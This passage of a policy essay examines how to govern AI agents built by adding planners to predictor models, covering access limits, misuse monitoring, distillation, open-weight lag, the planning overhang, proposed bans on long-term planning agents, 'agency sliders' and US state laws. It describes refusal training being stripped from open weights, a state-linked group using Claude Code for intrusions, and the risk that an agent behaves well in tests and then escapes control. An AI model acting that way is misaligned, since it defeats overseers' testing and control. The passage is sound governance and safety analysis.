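The developer could instead have people review the action queries. If a drug company wanted to compare 2,000 possible treatments, reviews at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. As with the health line, reviewers also couldn't tell from the questions what the user wants.

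Limiting the number of questions would hinder some planners more than others. Meta's robot arm needed about 8,000 predictions for each movement, so a limit of 1,000 questions a day would stop it before it moved. The chess program needs about 30 predictions per move and could still play 33 moves a day, and the health line could still advise 111 callers a day. The same limit would make an insurer wait 50 days for flood risks for 50,000 homes, even though it isn't running an agent.

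Checking customers is probably more practical than checking their questions. A developer could sell only to hospitals, laboratories and insurers that explain what they are doing and accept inspections. This would work best with a few large customers. A small charity or a researcher in a poor country might never pass the checks.

### Terms, blocks and bans

Leading AI companies mostly sell access to models that produce free-form text. They let customers build agents with these models and sell tools for doing so. Their terms restrict what people may do with an agent, for instance by banning its use to break into computers.

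Some companies have restricted other people's agent software. In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside programming agents that ran on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions, and in April it stopped those subscriptions from covering other outside agents, such as OpenClaw. It said that these programs put unusual strain on its systems. Customers could still run them if they paid for each token. The episode is good evidence that a company can recognise and block agent software on its own service. But Anthropic kept selling its own agent, so the episode doesn't show that any company wants to keep planners away from its model.

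Companies also monitor customers for misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated and closed the accounts, but the group had already succeeded in a few cases. Monitoring let the company stop an agent that was already running, which nobody could have done if the group had used a model with published weights.

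Several companies have accused rivals of training on their models' outputs, a practice called *distillation*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, using tools and reasoning as an agent. If the accusation is right, they were copying the planner more than the predictor, and the planner is easier to copy.

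Copying another developer's model has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading US models at offensive hacking tasks in a joint British and American government test, and suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible, because a model that learns from another model's answers would learn least about the subjects on which the other model refuses to help. But a rival that started late might also be weak at hacking for other reasons.

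### Weights that resist retraining

A developer who publishes a predictor's weights can't rely on the usual safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, to prevent harmful uses. AISI reports that people with access to the weights can often reverse such training easily, and that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

Leaving knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material about biological weapons. Further training on as much as 300 million tokens of such material did not restore the missing knowledge, and the filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests. The models could still use the dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt.

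This result is strong, but it concerns a narrow subject, and planning is a broad one. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have nearly all of human writing left. People pursue goals in almost everything they write, from recipes to court judgments, so filtering out planning would leave little text to train on. The result also doesn't apply to planners in outside software, because a user who compares a predictor's answers to action queries hasn't modified the weights.

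### Ninety-three days

A developer who perfectly controls access to its own predictor still has no control over a rival's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match scores closed models have already reached. On 3 December 2026, the figure was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates by subject, including Barry's for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's data on the length of tasks that agents can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model on a broad set of benchmarks.

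| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task an agent completes | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
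| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks | About 8 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. AISI found the same DeepSeek model about five months behind on short hacking tasks. But on a simulated 32-step attack, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the best at hacking even then. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, although AISI considers the evidence on long tasks weaker because it has fewer tests of them.

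By Mozilla's figures, the best closed model has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, while the best open model has an even chance at about 7 hours. Mozilla also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's latest doubling time for the best models is about 3.6 months, so progress in closed models has probably sped up.

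All these figures compare released models. Companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the lag behind those models must be longer.

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A lag of three to eight months is long enough for a bank to fix known faults in its software. Bengio and colleagues plan to use secure predictors for years of research on controlling agents, and if that plan needs everyone else to wait, the lag is much too short.

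After that lag, an attacker may not need to convert a predictor. The open-weight models in these comparisons are already trained to reason and use tools, and they are cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also cost much less than the leading models it nearly matched. So the possibility of converting a bare predictor adds danger mainly if the predictor is better than the agents people can already download. LawZero would give an attacker very little by publishing a small predictor today, but its choice of access would matter a great deal if it built the most accurate predictor in the world.

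### The planning overhang

Some people think that releasing strong predictors could make later agents more dangerous. Their argument is based on the idea of a *hardware overhang*, in which fast computers accumulate for years before anyone writes software that can make full use of them, so the software is powerful as soon as it arrives. In a *planning overhang*, the ability to forecast and plan accumulates in systems that have no goals. The first competent agent then doesn't need to be good at forecasting, because it can query the predictors.

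The jump could be large, because cutting an agent's unrecoverable errors from one step in 100 to one in 10,000 lets it finish jobs about 100 times as long. If people add loops from the start, they can learn from the failures of weaker agents first. If everyone waits until the predictor is that reliable, the first agent anyone runs will be the stronger one.

Supporters of the argument suggest building agents sooner and slowing down work on tools, so that the first agents with goals appear while there is little for them to query. They are also wary of safety research that only makes predictors more reliable. People already plan at human level, so raising a predictor to that level may help a future agent more than it helps people.

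One reply is that people can use the same predictors to defend against agents. A predictor that helps an agent find a weakness in a power grid can also help the grid's engineers find it first. It can also serve as a guardrail that checks the agent's actions. Building agents early would also leave researchers less time to learn how to control them.

The record since 2023 suggests that little overhang has built up. Hobbyists had GPT-4 running in loops within weeks of its release, and companies now train most of their leading models to take actions before selling them. The argument applies best to a policy that nobody has tried, in which developers keep releasing better predictors while a taboo or a law stops people from adding planners for years. The longer such a policy lasted, the larger the jump in capability would be when somebody broke it.

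### Controlling what agents are made from

A law can bind people who never agreed to a developer's terms. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time.

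The case for a ban is based on the difficulty of testing. If a capable agent can tell that it is in a test, it has a reason to behave well until people deploy it. If it can't tell, or the test gives it a real chance to escape control, the test is dangerous. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press summary of the article, adds that Cohen and colleagues didn't think any AI at the time could threaten human existence.

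A short program that applies the health line's formula fits the definition, because it ranks plans by how well they serve a goal. If the plans covered years and the predictor were good enough, the predictor and the program together would be a banned agent, even though nobody had trained an agent. The predictor alone would be legal, because it doesn't rank plans.

Cohen and colleagues want strict controls on the resources needed to build agents, as well as on finished agents. Their abstract mentions mandatory reporting and controls on production. If adding a planner is as easy as the experiments suggest, a strong predictor is the most important of those resources, and controls that left it out would cover only the part that is easy to add.

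Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators could exempt systems that purely imitate people, because such a system won't use its abilities for anything far beyond what people do. But in the same interview, he called it plausible that someone could retrain an imitator toward another goal and unlock abilities it had never shown. A regulator who accepts both points might let a company run an imitator but restrict who can get a copy of its weights.

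The proposal also needs a test of when an agent is "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a rough proxy, and accepted that any threshold would include some harmless systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that this proxy misses planning done after training. An agent that runs a long search with a small model may be more capable than a larger model that answers immediately. Limiting the computation an agent uses while it runs isn't a good substitute, because people can store the results of one search and use them in another, or spread the work over many computers.

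Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that any sequence of 99 actions carries very little risk, a regulator might allow 100. The rule works the same way whether the planning sits in the weights or in a loop, so it suits converted predictors better than a limit on training does. It assumes that risk grows gradually, which would be false of a fraud that takes 100 harmless-looking payments to set up and does its damage on the next one. Regulators also couldn't count the actions of an agent that someone runs in private on downloaded weights.

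### A dial for agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure agency directly and separately from intelligence. They divide it into three parts:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from one task to another.
- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking people.
- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

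A developer would train a small classifier to measure each part from the model's internal activity. The developer could then increase or decrease that activity, much as Venhoff and colleagues steered base models toward particular kinds of reasoning step. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". A research assistant might be set to high independence but low rigidity, so that it worked alone but still accepted correction.

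With such a measure, regulators could require tests before deployment, forbid any agent whose agency exceeds a fixed maximum, and set a lower maximum for sensitive uses such as power grids. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. Boddy and Joseph present this as a step toward reducing the risks that motivate Scientist AI while keeping some of the benefits of agents.

The sliders have not yet been tested, so nobody knows whether agency shows up in a model's activity clearly enough to measure. Even an accurate reading could miss a planner in the surrounding software. A bare predictor run in a loop might read close to zero on goal persistence, because the goal is kept at the top of a text file and not in the model. The sliders would also protect people only while the operator keeps them set, and anyone can become the operator by running downloaded weights.

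### What California and New York require

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have exposed developers to liability for some catastrophic harms, and opponents feared that it would discourage the release of open models. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that it would only have kept back models with a substantial risk of critical harm, and that it should do so.

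Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and mainly requires openness. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use of models and the protection of unreleased weights. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns.

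New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Neither law limits how well a system may plan, requires a licence for agents or bans publishing weights. Someone who writes a loop around another company's model doesn't train anything, so a frontier developer's duties don't apply to them. The threshold may also exclude some very capable models. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. If that's right, those models fall below California's threshold, though Anthropic would still have duties for any model above it. LawZero, with about $35 million in donations, wouldn't have to publish a framework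 even if it trained a predictor as large as the leading ones.

Developers have the least control over open models after release, and the US government hasn't made up for that. Mozilla reports that US officials debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for cybersecurity risks but doesn't so far seem to cover open ones.

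### Why Bengio wants a treaty

Bengio told Wiblin that technical safety "is not sufficient" and that countries need agreements on managing both the risks of AI and the power it brings. Companies and governments in a race have reason to neglect safety even when all of them would be better off if nobody did. A developer that refuses to build an agent doesn't remove that incentive for its rivals.

The simplest treaty he can imagine has three terms. Countries that develop advanced AI would do so safely, using Scientist AI or another method with strong assurances. They would not use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily. They would also share the benefits, because he thinks the arrangement would otherwise be unstable. He would like the whole world to take part, but would start with a group of countries, probably democracies.

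A treaty that permitted only agents with strong safety assurances would require inspectors to check which agents have them. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that train leading predictors, but a planner is much harder to find, since Veness and colleagues outlined theirs in 36 lines. Inspectors would probably have to control planners by monitoring predictors, which is easiest when only a few organisations have the best predictors.

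Keeping a predictor for internal use is the most effective way to stop outsiders from adding a planner, but insiders can still add one. This conflicts with Bengio's other aim. He wants several countries to decide together what the most capable systems may do, rather than one or two companies or governments, because he fears that a small group will use AI to seize power.
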